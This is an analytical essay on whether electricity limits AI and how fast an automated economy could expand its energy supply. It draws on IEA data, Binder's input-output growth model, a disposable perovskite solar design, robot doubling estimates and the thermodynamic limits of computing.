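Some AI work, especially training, can move to places with more power because nobody is waiting for an instant reply. Europe may have some room, since the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that the European Union's electricity use won't return to its 2021 level until 2028 at the earliest. But connections are slow there too. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, about 5 GW more than the country's present peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Developers in the Middle East plan almost 10 GW of data centres, roughly ten times what the region has now. The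 2026 war has made those plans riskier, and combatants have targeted data centres in conflict zones.

### American and Chinese electricity

China is expanding its electricity supply much faster than the United States. China's National Energy Administration reported that the country's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, mostly from solar and wind. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 GW of new capacity, including batteries, at large American plants.

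This tenfold gap in capacity exaggerates the difference in electricity produced, because solar panels produce nothing at night and batteries only store what other plants generate. China used roughly 500 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024 (growth of about 5%), which is about five times the US increase of roughly 100 TWh (a little over 2%). Still, China's increase was about as large as the total electricity use of the world's data centres.

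The United States has more AI computing than China, although China generates more electricity, which suggests that electricity may not be the main limit on AI. The US leads largely because American companies design the best AI chips, have more money to buy them, and don't face the export controls that restrict China's purchases. Some Chinese computing capacity also seems to lack customers. The IEA notes that senior Chinese officials, including the president, have warned against building too many data centres, and that developers cancelled many projects in late 2025.

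So China's plentiful electricity hasn't been enough without chips. The comparison is weaker evidence of what would happen to an American company that has chips but can't get a grid connection in Virginia. China's advantage in electricity would matter most if its chip industry caught up while the American grid kept growing slowly.

### What electricity costs an AI company

In an example from Binder's work on industrial growth, a server with eight AI chips, together with its share of the building, cooling and network, costs about $425,000 and draws about 12 kilowatts (kW). Running continuously, it uses about 105,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year (12 kW × 8,760 hours), which costs $8,400 at 8 cents per kWh. If the equipment lasts four years, its purchase price comes to $106,250 a year, so electricity is about 7% of the annual total of $114,700.

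This share could be somewhat higher, because the building lasts longer than the chips, or lower, because the calculation leaves out interest. The IEA puts the capital cost of an advanced AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, a little above Binder's figure. With the IEA's figure, electricity would be 5% to 7% of the yearly cost. Both shares are far below the half that Erdil and Besiroglu assumed in their deliberately cautious estimate.

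Because the share is so small, even large price rises do little damage. *Power Hungry* (2025), by Christian Bogmans and colleagues at the IMF, estimates the effect of data centres on electricity prices. It puts projected power use up to 2030 into a model of many countries' economies, in which prices adjust until supply equals demand. If renewable power and transmission lines expand slowly, American electricity prices end up 8.6% higher in the model.

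| Change in the price of electricity | Rise in the server's total cost |
|---|---|
| 8.6% (the IMF's slow-supply case) | 0.6% |
| 1.3 cents per kWh (the rise in PJM's capacity price, spread over a day's steady use) | 1.2% |
| Doubling | 7% |
| Tripling | 15% |

Households and factories would notice these increases much more than AI companies. The IMF economists have warned that slow supply could also curb the AI industry, but their price estimate gives little reason to expect that. It is hard to represent a queue in this kind of model, because anyone who pays the market price gets electricity. A company facing a seven-year wait can't buy power at 8.6% above the normal price, or at any other price the model would produce.

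Waiting for power is expensive for a company that has already bought this server. The $425,000 is spent, so the server is worth running as long as its output is worth more than the electricity it uses. If customers pay just enough to cover the server's full cost of $114,700 a year, the company could pay up to $1.09 per kWh, nearly 14 times the usual price, and still do better than leaving the server off.

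Building a power supply is affordable too. A gas plant that costs $2,400 per kilowatt and has 70% spare capacity would cost about $4,100 for each kilowatt the data centre uses, around a tenth of the data centre's own cost. According to the IEA's comparison, even a nuclear plant costs only a tenth to a fifth as much per kilowatt as an advanced AI data centre.

The price of electricity therefore hardly restrains AI, but a physical delay in supplying it can. A high bid may get one company a turbine that another had ordered, but it can't double the turbine factory's output by next month. German industry was in a similar position with gas in 2022, when gas was a small part of its costs and hard to replace quickly. AI's dependence on electricity is more extreme in one way, because a chip can't compute anything without it.

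### Energy, chips or capital

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the cost of AI would eventually converge to the cost of energy. Electricity is now 7% of the total. For it to reach even half, the server and its building would have to become almost 13 times cheaper while using the same amount of power. Automated factories could achieve this by making chips cheaply, and competition could achieve part of it, since AI chips now sell for far more than they cost to make. Altman's claim is about the future, so today's costs neither support nor refute it. Even if it came true, that would not show that energy was scarce. If chips became almost free and electricity stayed at 8 cents, nearly all of AI's cost would be energy, but AI would be very cheap.

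In 2025 Krugman argued that the American grid had no power to spare for the data centres under construction, and that companies might stop investing once they realised this. Because AI investment was then providing more than half of American growth, a sudden stop could cause a recession. So far neither has happened. The largest data-centre companies planned to invest $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025, and the American economy was still growing in the third quarter. Investment on this scale shows that companies expect to find a way to run their data centres, but not that power is plentiful, because they may be paying now for sites that will open late.

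The IEA's own evidence suggests that chips were limiting AI at least as much as electricity in early 2026. AI processors need very fast memory, and the IEA calls the world's capacity to produce it a binding constraint on the number of AI servers. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes around two years to bring into operation, so the shortage could last until at least late 2027. Analysts think that until then there will be enough memory for at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year. Chip makers also use helium to cool and clean their equipment, and the war in the Middle East has cut off much of the supply from Qatar, which used to provide a third of the world's helium.

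Capital could run short as well. The IEA estimates that data centres will need $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030. In 2026, the largest companies will spend almost all the cash from their operations on capital investment, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders. If lenders lost confidence, companies would build fewer sites even where power and chips were available.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in late 2025 that the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. This is direct evidence of a power shortage from one of the largest buyers of chips, though buildings can be late for reasons other than electricity. The memory shortage had also only begun to tighten when he said it, so chips may have become scarcer than powered buildings a few months later.

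Share prices suggest that equipment is scarcer than energy itself. The IEA examined share prices since the launch of ChatGPT and found that AI had not raised those of energy companies in general, because its demand is too small a part of the energy market. The share prices of gas turbine and electrical equipment makers did become more closely tied to AI, as did those of some nuclear companies and energy startups. Investors seem to expect long waits for machinery and grid connections rather than a fuel shortage.

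On this evidence, electricity supply already determines where many AI data centres are built and when they open, especially in the United States. Worldwide, memory production looks like the tighter limit until about the end of 2027. The tighter limit can also switch between the two, because a company short of one has less use for the other.

Several kinds of data would help settle whether electricity is limiting AI now. If power is the limit, chips should pile up in warehouses and sell cheaply second-hand, while rents should rise sharply for buildings with a live power connection. If chips are the limit, buildings with power should stand half empty. If capital is the limit, chips and power should both get easier to find while borrowing gets more expensive. Idle chips are the least reliable of these signs, since a company that expects a delay will order its chips later. Records of why each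 site was late would be better evidence, if they separated grid connection delays from those caused by permits, construction or financing.

The premium that data centres pay for electricity can show how short of power they are, because we know roughly how high it could go. A data centre that paid 12 cents per kWh for on-site gas instead of 8 cents for grid power would be paying to avoid an inconvenience. One that paid 80 cents would be short of power in the full economic sense, because a few more kilowatts would be worth far more to it than the normal price. New memory factories will provide another test. If they open in 2028 and the number of working AI servers still grows no faster, a chip shortage can no longer be the explanation.

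## How fast could an automated economy build its own energy supply?

Transformers, turbines and power lines take years to plan, approve and build when people do the work. If robots did that work and also built more robots, the energy supply could grow much faster. Lemoine's model of robots and solar panels described such a loop but gave no realistic speed for it. Using data on American industry, Damon Binder of the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving estimates that the energy supply could double every one to two years with current technology, once the economy had adjusted. Binder calculates that it could double in weeks with solar equipment designed for fast growth.

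### What industries need from one another

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a series of essays, starts from the US government's input-output tables. These tables list what each of about 400 industries buys from every other industry to produce a dollar of output. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns and how fast they wear out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief projected US steel demand for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

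Binder replaces the workers in these tables with machines. A $30,000 robot body working around the clock does the physical work of about four people, and a $425,000 server does the mental work of more than a hundred. Binder then finds the maximum reinvestment growth rate, which is the fastest the economy can grow if all output goes into building more capacity. It is also called the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to calculate it.

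An economy with only two industries illustrates the method. Suppose that adding capacity takes these amounts of electricity and machinery:

| To produce one more unit a year of | Electricity needed | Machinery needed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 unit | 0.5 units |
| Machinery | 0.5 units | 0.25 units |

If the economy makes 2 units of electricity and 1 unit of machinery a year, it can expand both at a rate of 0.8 a year. At that rate, it adds capacity for 1.6 more units of electricity and 0.8 more units of machinery. This takes 1.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 units of electricity and 1.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1 unit of machinery, which is its entire output. With any other mix, one product would run short and some of the other would be wasted. Growth compounds continuously, so the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the rate, or about ten months here.

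For any number of industries, the condition is

$$x = g\,M x$$

where $x$ lists the output of each industry, $M$ is a table like the one above and $g$ is the growth rate. The solution for $g$ is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of $M$.

An industry's payback time is how long it takes to produce as much of its own product as went into building it, directly or through its suppliers. In the example, electricity's payback time is one year and machinery's is three months. If the electricity industry produces $E$ units a year and has a payback time of $T$ years, expanding it at rate $g$ takes at least $gET$ units of electricity a year. That can't exceed $E$, so $g$ can't exceed $1/T$. Every industry's payback time therefore limits the growth of the whole economy.

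The example also shows how to find the input that most limits growth. Free machinery would raise growth only from 0.8 to 1 a year, while free electricity would raise it to 4 a year.

Using the real tables and assuming factories run around the clock, *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a maximum growth rate of 0.79 a year, a doubling time of about 11 months. Costlier mining and energy, along with construction delays, lower the rate to 0.59. It falls to 0.32 if people also consume part of the output, as a standard model of saving suggests they would. That rate compounds to 38% a year, which is still above the threshold for explosive growth, and it assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots.

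### What if energy were free?

To test how much energy matters, Binder repeats the calculation after removing the offices, drivers' cabs and other capital that only human workers need.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Free energy | about 1.5 | 5.5 months |
| Everything electric, with solar power | 0.48 | 17 months |

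If energy were free, growth with present fuels would be about 30% faster, so energy is an important limit but not the dominant one. Oil and gas extraction has the longest payback time of any industry, at 40 days, followed by electricity at 30 days. A 40-day payback time would allow a growth rate of 9 per year, so no single industry explains why the maximum is only 1.15 per year. The maximum is lower because each industry needs the products of many others. If energy were free, the main limit would be the industries that make machine tools, steel and other capital goods.

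In the solar economy, electricity's payback time rises to 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 a year even if every other industry's equipment cost nothing. The actual maximum, 0.48, is close to that limit, so electricity is the binding input. A solar panel uses nearly all the energy it will ever need before it produces any, and in this economy all of that energy is electricity, whereas a gas plant takes less energy to build but needs fuel throughout its life.

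The payback time of solar power is therefore one of the most important numbers in this dispute. Engineering estimates of payback time for current power sources are around one year. But the EROI that Lemoine uses for solar panels implies a payback time of about four years, which would limit energy growth to a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually. At that rate, an economy running on today's solar panels would fall just short of explosive growth.

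In an earlier set of results that still includes offices and other capital for human workers, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives growth rates of 0.79 per year with present fuels (doubling in about 11 months), 0.50 with nuclear power (about 17 months) and 0.45 with solar power and four-hour batteries (about 18 months). The nuclear and solar figures use projected 2030 costs. The similarity between 0.45 and 0.48 means little because the two sets make different assumptions about workplaces, equipment and storage.

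Fossil fuels would support the faster rate only for a while. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of machines and buildings with current methods would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would use 2,500 to 3,500 billion. So oil would run short between the first doubling and the third.

Gas would last until the capital stock was eight to ten times as large, and coal would last much longer. Chemical plants can turn both into liquid fuel, so a lack of oil would not necessarily end the boom. But burning that much coal would be catastrophic for the climate. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would have to grow at the slower solar or nuclear rate, and Binder expects it to double in closer to two years than one.

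### Starting from today's economy

All these rates describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy produces many consumer goods and services but comparatively little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition across 71 industries, assuming full automation is already possible and people's consumption never falls below today's level.

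Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States makes so little of either compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, which include electricity, expand the most slowly of the essential industries because they are already large and adding capacity takes a lot of equipment.

| Conditions | Years to double utilities output | Years to double it again |
|---|---|---|
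| Present operating hours, no delays | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Round-the-clock operation, no delays | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Round-the-clock operation, half-year delays, 50% of output saved | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Round-the-clock operation, one-year delays, 30% of output saved | 6.7 | over 3 |

Binder summarizes these results as electricity doubling in about four years and again in another two. Doubling in four years means growing by an average of 19% a year, so even in this model energy would grow more slowly than the 30% threshold for the first few years. That average would still be nearly four times the growth rate of China's electricity use in 2025.

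The model has a planner who puts every machine to its best use, whereas real investors would make mistakes and start late. But a simpler calculation in the same essay suggests that a slow start would delay growth less than one might expect. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of GDP into automated industry, and in about twelve if they put in only 0.1%. Compounding makes up for most of the difference in initial investment, as long as automated industry reinvests what it earns.

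Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save at most a few months, because most of them produce things people need, and houses contain little that is useful in a factory.

### How little energy could a solar panel take?

Binder asks how short the energy payback time of a solar power system could become with better technology. The payback time depends on how much material the system contains and how much energy it takes to make each kilogram.

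Thermodynamics sets a minimum for the second quantity. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes at least a certain amount of energy, whatever the process. This minimum is the difference in Gibbs free energy between the raw materials and the product, which chemists can calculate from standard tables.

| Material | Energy to make it today, megajoules per kilogram | Thermodynamic minimum |
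|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |

The minimum energy needed to make copper is below zero because its ores contain sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than it takes to separate the metal. In practice, copper takes a lot of energy because producing a tonne of it means digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Even very capable AI could not make these metals with a tenth of the energy.

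Using less material saves much more. Current solar panels contain glass and metal frames that protect them for 25 years or more. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel only has to last long enough to help build its replacements, so Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting that farmers spread over soil. Robots would roll it out and staple it to the ground.

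The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A square metre of film takes 4.1 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts in a sunny place. At that rate, the film would take 28 hours to generate the energy used to make it.

A working power supply also needs cables, converters, batteries and a transmission line. For a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres, the payback time divides up as follows:

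| Part of the system | Payback time with today's processes | At the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 1.8 days | 0.5 days |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 6.6 days | 2.3 days |
| Batteries | 2.0 days | 0.6 days |
| Total | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

Moving the electricity takes more than three times as much energy as making the panels, mainly because of the aluminium in the line and the steel in its towers. Factories close to the panels would need much less. With storage but no long-distance line, the total is 4.3 days.

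Replacing the whole system every year would use only about 3% of the electricity it produced. By the usual definition, that is an EROI of about 35, several times the 7.75 that Lemoine uses for ordinary panels. But supplying the world's present energy use of about 18 terawatts would take roughly 45 million tonnes of disposable plastic film a year.

### Adding the factories

The 10.4-day figure excludes the energy needed to build the smelters, plastics plants and robots that make the system. A factory that runs for decades spreads this energy over a huge amount of output. But in an economy growing by 5% a day, the average factory is only 20 days old, so it has spread that energy over much less output.

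For each step in production, Binder estimates a breakeven time, which is how long a plant must run before it has used as much energy in production as went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell breaks even in about 16 days. If the economy grows at rate $g$, a step that adds $t_i$ days to the payback time and has a breakeven time of $b_i$ really adds $t_i(1 + g\,b_i)$ days. Growth at the maximum rate then satisfies

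$$g\,(T + gC) = 1, \qquad T = \sum_i t_i, \qquad C = \sum_i t_i b_i$$

For the 1,000-kilometre system, $T$ is 10.4 days and $C$ is 154 square days. Solving the equation gives growth of about 5.4% a day, or a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen the doubling time a little. In an economy growing this fast, energy spent a week before a panel starts working could have produced 45% more energy by then. Binder allows a week or more for refining copper, a day before the panels get sunlight, and two to five weeks for building most factories. These delays raise the doubling time to 16 days. If materials also take up to 12 days to move from one step to the next, it rises to about a month at most.

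Nobody has built such a system. Perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but companies do not yet make them at scale. The design also needs the cells to survive a year outdoors under a thin layer of plastic. A catalyst in the batteries would have to last a year too, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. The calculation also assumes that robots do all the work.

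AI did much of the theoretical engineering. Binder developed the design with the AI model Claude Opus 4.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 worked out the lightest possible plant for each of 36 production processes. Claude also estimated how long each plant would take to build. Comparing the plants with today's industries provides some check on this work. Relative to what they process, most of the ten most important plants take between one-sixth as much energy to build as their present-day counterparts and the same amount. With the capital that factories use today, the doubling time would be 32 days.

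This check covers the factories but not the panels or batteries. If the whole system needed ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, including ten times as many factories, the formula above would give a doubling time of about 80 days before delays. That is still well below the 5.5 months that the rest of the economy would need if energy were free and other methods stayed as they are now. Even an error that large would therefore not make energy the binding input again. The 16-day figure is also not a forecast for the economy, because other industries would limit growth long before energy did.

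### How fast could robots multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar (2025) focus on robots instead of energy in *The Industrial Explosion*. They expect growth to begin when AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the physical work and build more robots. In a final stage, very small machines would build things at close to the fastest speed physics allows.

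They estimate the first doubling time of the robot population in two ways. American manufacturing adds about half as much value each year as its physical capital is worth, so it could reproduce that capital in about two years. Running factories day and night under better management might reduce this to a year or less. The second method starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. After adding the cost of building new factories quickly and subtracting the cost of human thinking that AI would replace, they again get about a year.

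This agrees well with Binder's results, but the two estimates are not independent. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the first method, and they give less weight to the second method. They call their work a rough research note, and in one place they put the initial doubling time at "a few years" instead of one year.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. In many industries, costs halve after a certain number of doublings in cumulative production. If robots follow the same pattern, their growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of their number. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. These animals show that physics allows such speeds, but a robot economy would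 also have to build power lines and chip factories.

Energy could become the bottleneck later because its costs tend to fall more slowly with production than those of computer hardware. In Davidson and Hadshar's figures, costs halve after 1 to 2.5 doublings of production in computer hardware industries and after 2 to 10 in energy industries. If robots got cheaper as quickly as hardware does, their number could soon grow faster than the power supply. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that some other type of capital could hold growth back in this way. They consider energy the final limit on the number of robots, but expect doubling times to become very short before the economy reaches it.

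### Clouds, land and minerals

Binder's batteries hold about twelve hours' supply, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week or a dark winter. Most of the system's energy goes into moving electricity, so doubling the panels, with their cables and converters, would lengthen the payback time by only two to three days, and doubling the batteries would add another two. Extra panels and batteries would not help much during a long spell with hardly any sun, but transmission lines could connect regions with different weather, and some factories could slow down. Storage is a greater problem with present technology. In the results that include human workplaces, adding four-hour batteries, which would not last a night, to solar power lowers the maximum growth rate from 0.68 to 0.45 at 2030 costs.

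Land would become scarce only after several doublings of energy supply. At 40 watts per square metre, supplying the world's present energy use would take about 450,000 square kilometres of panels, or 0.3% of all land. Covering all land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, just over eight doublings of present use. If supply doubled every year, it would reach that limit in just over eight years. If it doubled every 16 days, it would do so in less than five months. Long before then, people would object to losing farms and forests, and the waste heat would begin to matter.

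Some minerals would run short earlier. At about 100 terawatts, the panels would use up the known reserves of caesium and iodine. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, although extracting it costs more, and perovskites without caesium should be possible. Tin would run short near 1,000 terawatts, while copper would last until panels covered much of the land. These shortages affect particular panel designs, and an economy with that much energy and engineering labour would probably find alternatives. Caesium is the hardest problem, because the shortage would come within three doublings and Binder has not worked out a replacement design.

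### Could chip factories keep up?

Chip factories are among the most complex in the world, and today's memory shortage shows how long they take to raise output when demand grows. An automated economy would need chips for its robots as well as its data centres. If chip production could double only every few years, doubling solar panel production faster than that would be of little use.

Binder replies that computing makes up a small part of the capital. Data centres account for about 0.5% of output in the fastest-growing economy and robots for 1.4%. Even if robots and the compute needed to replace people both cost ten times as much, the maximum growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.46. An industry with long lead times can also start out larger than it needs to be, so that enough factories are always under construction.

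This works better for an economy that has already adjusted than for one that has just begun to automate. The tables also treat semiconductors as a single industry, so they can't show whether the most advanced chipmaking machines would be a bottleneck. The estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain spans four orders of magnitude, but Binder tests only a tenfold increase. If AI workers needed a hundred times as much compute as assumed, chips and the electricity to run them would take a much larger share of output. Binder accepts that robots and chips could limit growth more than energy does, and that their long supply chains make this hard to calculate from physical principles.

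### Using today's prices

The tables record purchases in dollars, and an industrial boom would greatly change prices, but this has no direct effect on the maximum growth rate. If machinery in the two-industry example became twice as expensive, the machinery needed for each unit of electricity capacity would cost twice as much, but adding capacity to make a dollar's worth of machinery a year would take only half as much electricity. The two changes cancel, so growth stays at 0.8. Only the shares of output would change, which is why Binder warns against taking the 0.5% and 1.4% too literally.

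A more serious objection is that companies chose today's production methods to suit today's prices. They save labour because it is expensive, and they buy durable machines because borrowing is cheap. If prices changed, companies would switch methods only if the new ones worked better, so estimates based on today's methods are too low. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, with free labour, American methods from 1947 would have allowed more than twice the growth of 2017 methods, because factories then used more workers and less machinery. Combining old methods with shorter-lived equipment and better management gives a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

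That range is much less certain than the original estimate because some comparisons across decades involve products that have changed a lot, and nobody knows how cheaply engineers could build machines meant to last only a few years. The range also excludes the rising cost of extracting oil and minerals, which would move it in the opposite direction.

### Would anyone build it?

Binder argues that an automated economy would grow fast even if people consumed a large part of its output. This matters because an economy that reinvested everything would be of little use to them. If it reinvested half, the economy and its supply of consumer goods would both double every 20 months. Giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so there is enough unmet demand for at least three doublings. After that, growth would depend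 on people wanting much more than wealthy Americans have now, or on governments competing for military power.

Regulation could have a larger effect. The fastest construction times in the series assume that regulators cause no delay at all, whereas companies in many places now wait 5 to 10 years for a grid connection. The third essay gives a simple formula for an economy with one industry, where $a$ is the maximum growth rate without delays and $\tau$ is the delay before new capital starts working:

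$$g = a\,e^{-g\tau}$$

With the solar economy's rate of 0.48 and a five-year delay, growth falls to 0.19 a year, or about 21%, and energy doubles every 3.7 years. Raising $a$ to 1.15 would shorten the doubling time only to about 2.5 years, because long delays matter more than the equipment's productivity. An automated economy with today's permits and queues would therefore grow much faster than any country does now, but not explosively if it ran on today's solar technology.

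Binder doubts that such restrictions would last. If one country held back while another doubled its industry every year, a two-year lead would give the second four times the first's production. Forethought's podcast episode with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, also covers why competition makes restraint unstable. This plausibly describes rivalry between great powers, but it doesn't explain why governments that compete intensely today still let local opponents block power lines for years. They might behave differently if the gains were 50% a year instead of a few per cent.

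Commenting on the same episode, Grilo (2026) accepts in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analysis reveals very little about how likely it is. That seems right, because a maximum growth rate assumes that AI can do all the work, that investors and governments want the fastest growth available, and that nobody blocks it, and input-output tables contain no evidence about whether these assumptions hold.

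## Where do efficiency limits and waste heat cap output?

An economy that kept doubling its energy supply would eventually meet limits that no amount of building could remove. An identity separates the two ways in which its output could keep growing:

$$Y = E \times \frac{Y}{E}$$

Output is energy use multiplied by output per unit of energy. If energy use could rise a hundredfold and output per unit of energy tenfold, output could rise a thousandfold, which would take 26 years at 30% annual growth. Physics limits energy use because nearly all of the energy ends up as heat, which has to leave the planet. Physics also sets a minimum amount of energy for particular tasks, such as smelting aluminium or erasing computer memory. It is much less clear whether physics limits the value of what those tasks produce.

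### The least energy a computer can use

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases an amount of heat of at least

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. After erasure, a memory cell holds a 0 whether it held a 0 or a 1 before. Its entropy has fallen, so by the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of its surroundings must rise by at least as much, and they warm up slightly. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits all the time. A chip that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 can't recover the original numbers.

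Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that a simple operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which means Landauer's limit would allow at most 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips perform about 10¹³, so they could become at most roughly three million times more efficient.

Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* reports a far larger gap, calculated by Alec Litowitz, Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov. They estimate that a token, a piece of text three or four characters long, carries 12 bits, and that chips use about 50 quintillion times the minimum energy for that many bits. But this minimum covers only the bits in the answer, not the computation that produces it. If a model does 200 billion operations per token, at ten bits per operation, even a perfect chip would use 170 billion times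 the minimum for the token itself. Closing the whole gap would require both better chips and models that do almost no arithmetic.

CMOS chips, the kind used today, will probably stop well short of Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add up the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's limit to store a bit reliably, and even a very simple operation switches about 30 transistors. Their central estimate is that CMOS chips could become 200 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, and their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

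The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, a 200-fold improvement takes 16 years, so chips like the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, would reach their limit in the late 2030s. Getting from today's chips to Landauer's limit would take about 44 years. AI that designed chips could shorten both periods, but reaching Landauer's limit would also require a different kind of hardware.

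Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes the only known way to avoid the limit, which is to keep enough information to reconstruct the inputs of every step and to recover the energy instead of letting it turn into heat. This approach, called reversible computing, has no known minimum energy. Ho and colleagues leave it out of their estimate because it would require substantial changes to chip design.

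In technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, the economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same physics, that explosive growth of AI can't cause explosive economic growth. Real computers work far from thermodynamic equilibrium, so they can't reach Landauer's limit even in theory. Probably no computer can find the most efficient design, and any savings would lead to more use.

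The point about real computers is sound, but it supports a much weaker conclusion. If the best possible chip used a thousand times Landauer's minimum energy, today's chips could still become about 3,000 times more energy-efficient, which could leave room for a very large boom. Engineers can also improve chips without finding the best possible design. The essay doesn't estimate how much growth its constraints would allow.

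Better software could improve efficiency more than better chips could. Forethought guesses that it could make AI training about a trillion times more efficient. This guess starts from a future model trained with 100,000 times as many operations as a human brain performs while growing up, and adds large gains from better data and learning methods. Forethought calls the work a rough research note, and the software figure is its least certain part.

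Computers could therefore produce far more cognition from each joule. The direct effect on the economy's energy use would be tiny, because AI data centres account for so little of it. Epoch AI puts their total capacity at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or 0.15% of the rate at which the world uses energy. The extra cognition would raise output, but with diminishing returns if physical work didn't increase too. In the model that Growiec and colleagues fitted to American data, unlimited software raised output about 61-fold with hardware fixed.

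### Saving energy elsewhere

Physical work offers less room for efficiency gains than computing. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the thermodynamic minimum energy, although most engines and heating systems are much further from their minimums. AI could help close these gaps by designing better machines and running existing ones more efficiently.

The evidence so far comes mostly from single tasks. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites a 40% cut in the energy needed to cool data centres, which engineers achieved with deep reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning. If cooling takes a fifth of a site's electricity, this saves 8% of the total. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so the same saving at every site would cut world electricity use by less than 0.2%.

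Zhu and Zhu also suggest that AI could plan better routes for the world's 40,000 or so large ships, using tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing to save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. A tonne of ship fuel holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so the fuel saved would hold thousands of times more energy than the computing used. But they give no measurements of the savings, and even 30,000 tonnes a day would be less than 0.1% of world energy use.

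Larger savings would have to come from many applications at once. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, mentions heating, cooling and power grids, and expects many of the savings to come from older kinds of machine learning. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total savings. Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, consider all the effects of deploying AI deeply uncertain, and think its effects on the wider economy are harder to analyse than its own electricity use.

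Zhu and Zhu propose tracking the balance between AI's savings and its own energy use:

$$E_{\text{total}} = E_{\text{base}} - E_{\text{saved}} + E_{\text{AI}}$$

If one joule of computing permanently removes the need for ten joules elsewhere, more computing lowers total energy use. They expect computing to lower the total at first and raise it later. The reversal seems likely if AI keeps growing, because savings can't exceed the energy people would otherwise use, while AI's own use has no such limit. In their illustration, savings stop growing faster than AI's energy use when AI manages about three times as much production as people do now, a figure they don't estimate from data.

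Some savings also disappear because people use more of whatever has become cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. Suppose a machine becomes twice as efficient, and the same work takes 50 units of energy instead of 100. If people then use it 20% more, energy use falls to 60 instead of 50, so the rebound is 20% of the expected saving. If they use it two and a half times as much, energy use rises to 125. William Stanley Jevons described this kind of increase in 1865, when efficient steam engines had made coal worth using in many more industries and Britain's total coal use had risen sharply.

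AI seems to fit Jevons's pattern. Chicago Booth reports that the price of a million tokens fell from $60 to 6 cents between late 2021 and late 2024, while demand surged. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If those chips became 40% more efficient annually, the power needed to run them still grew by about 80% a year.

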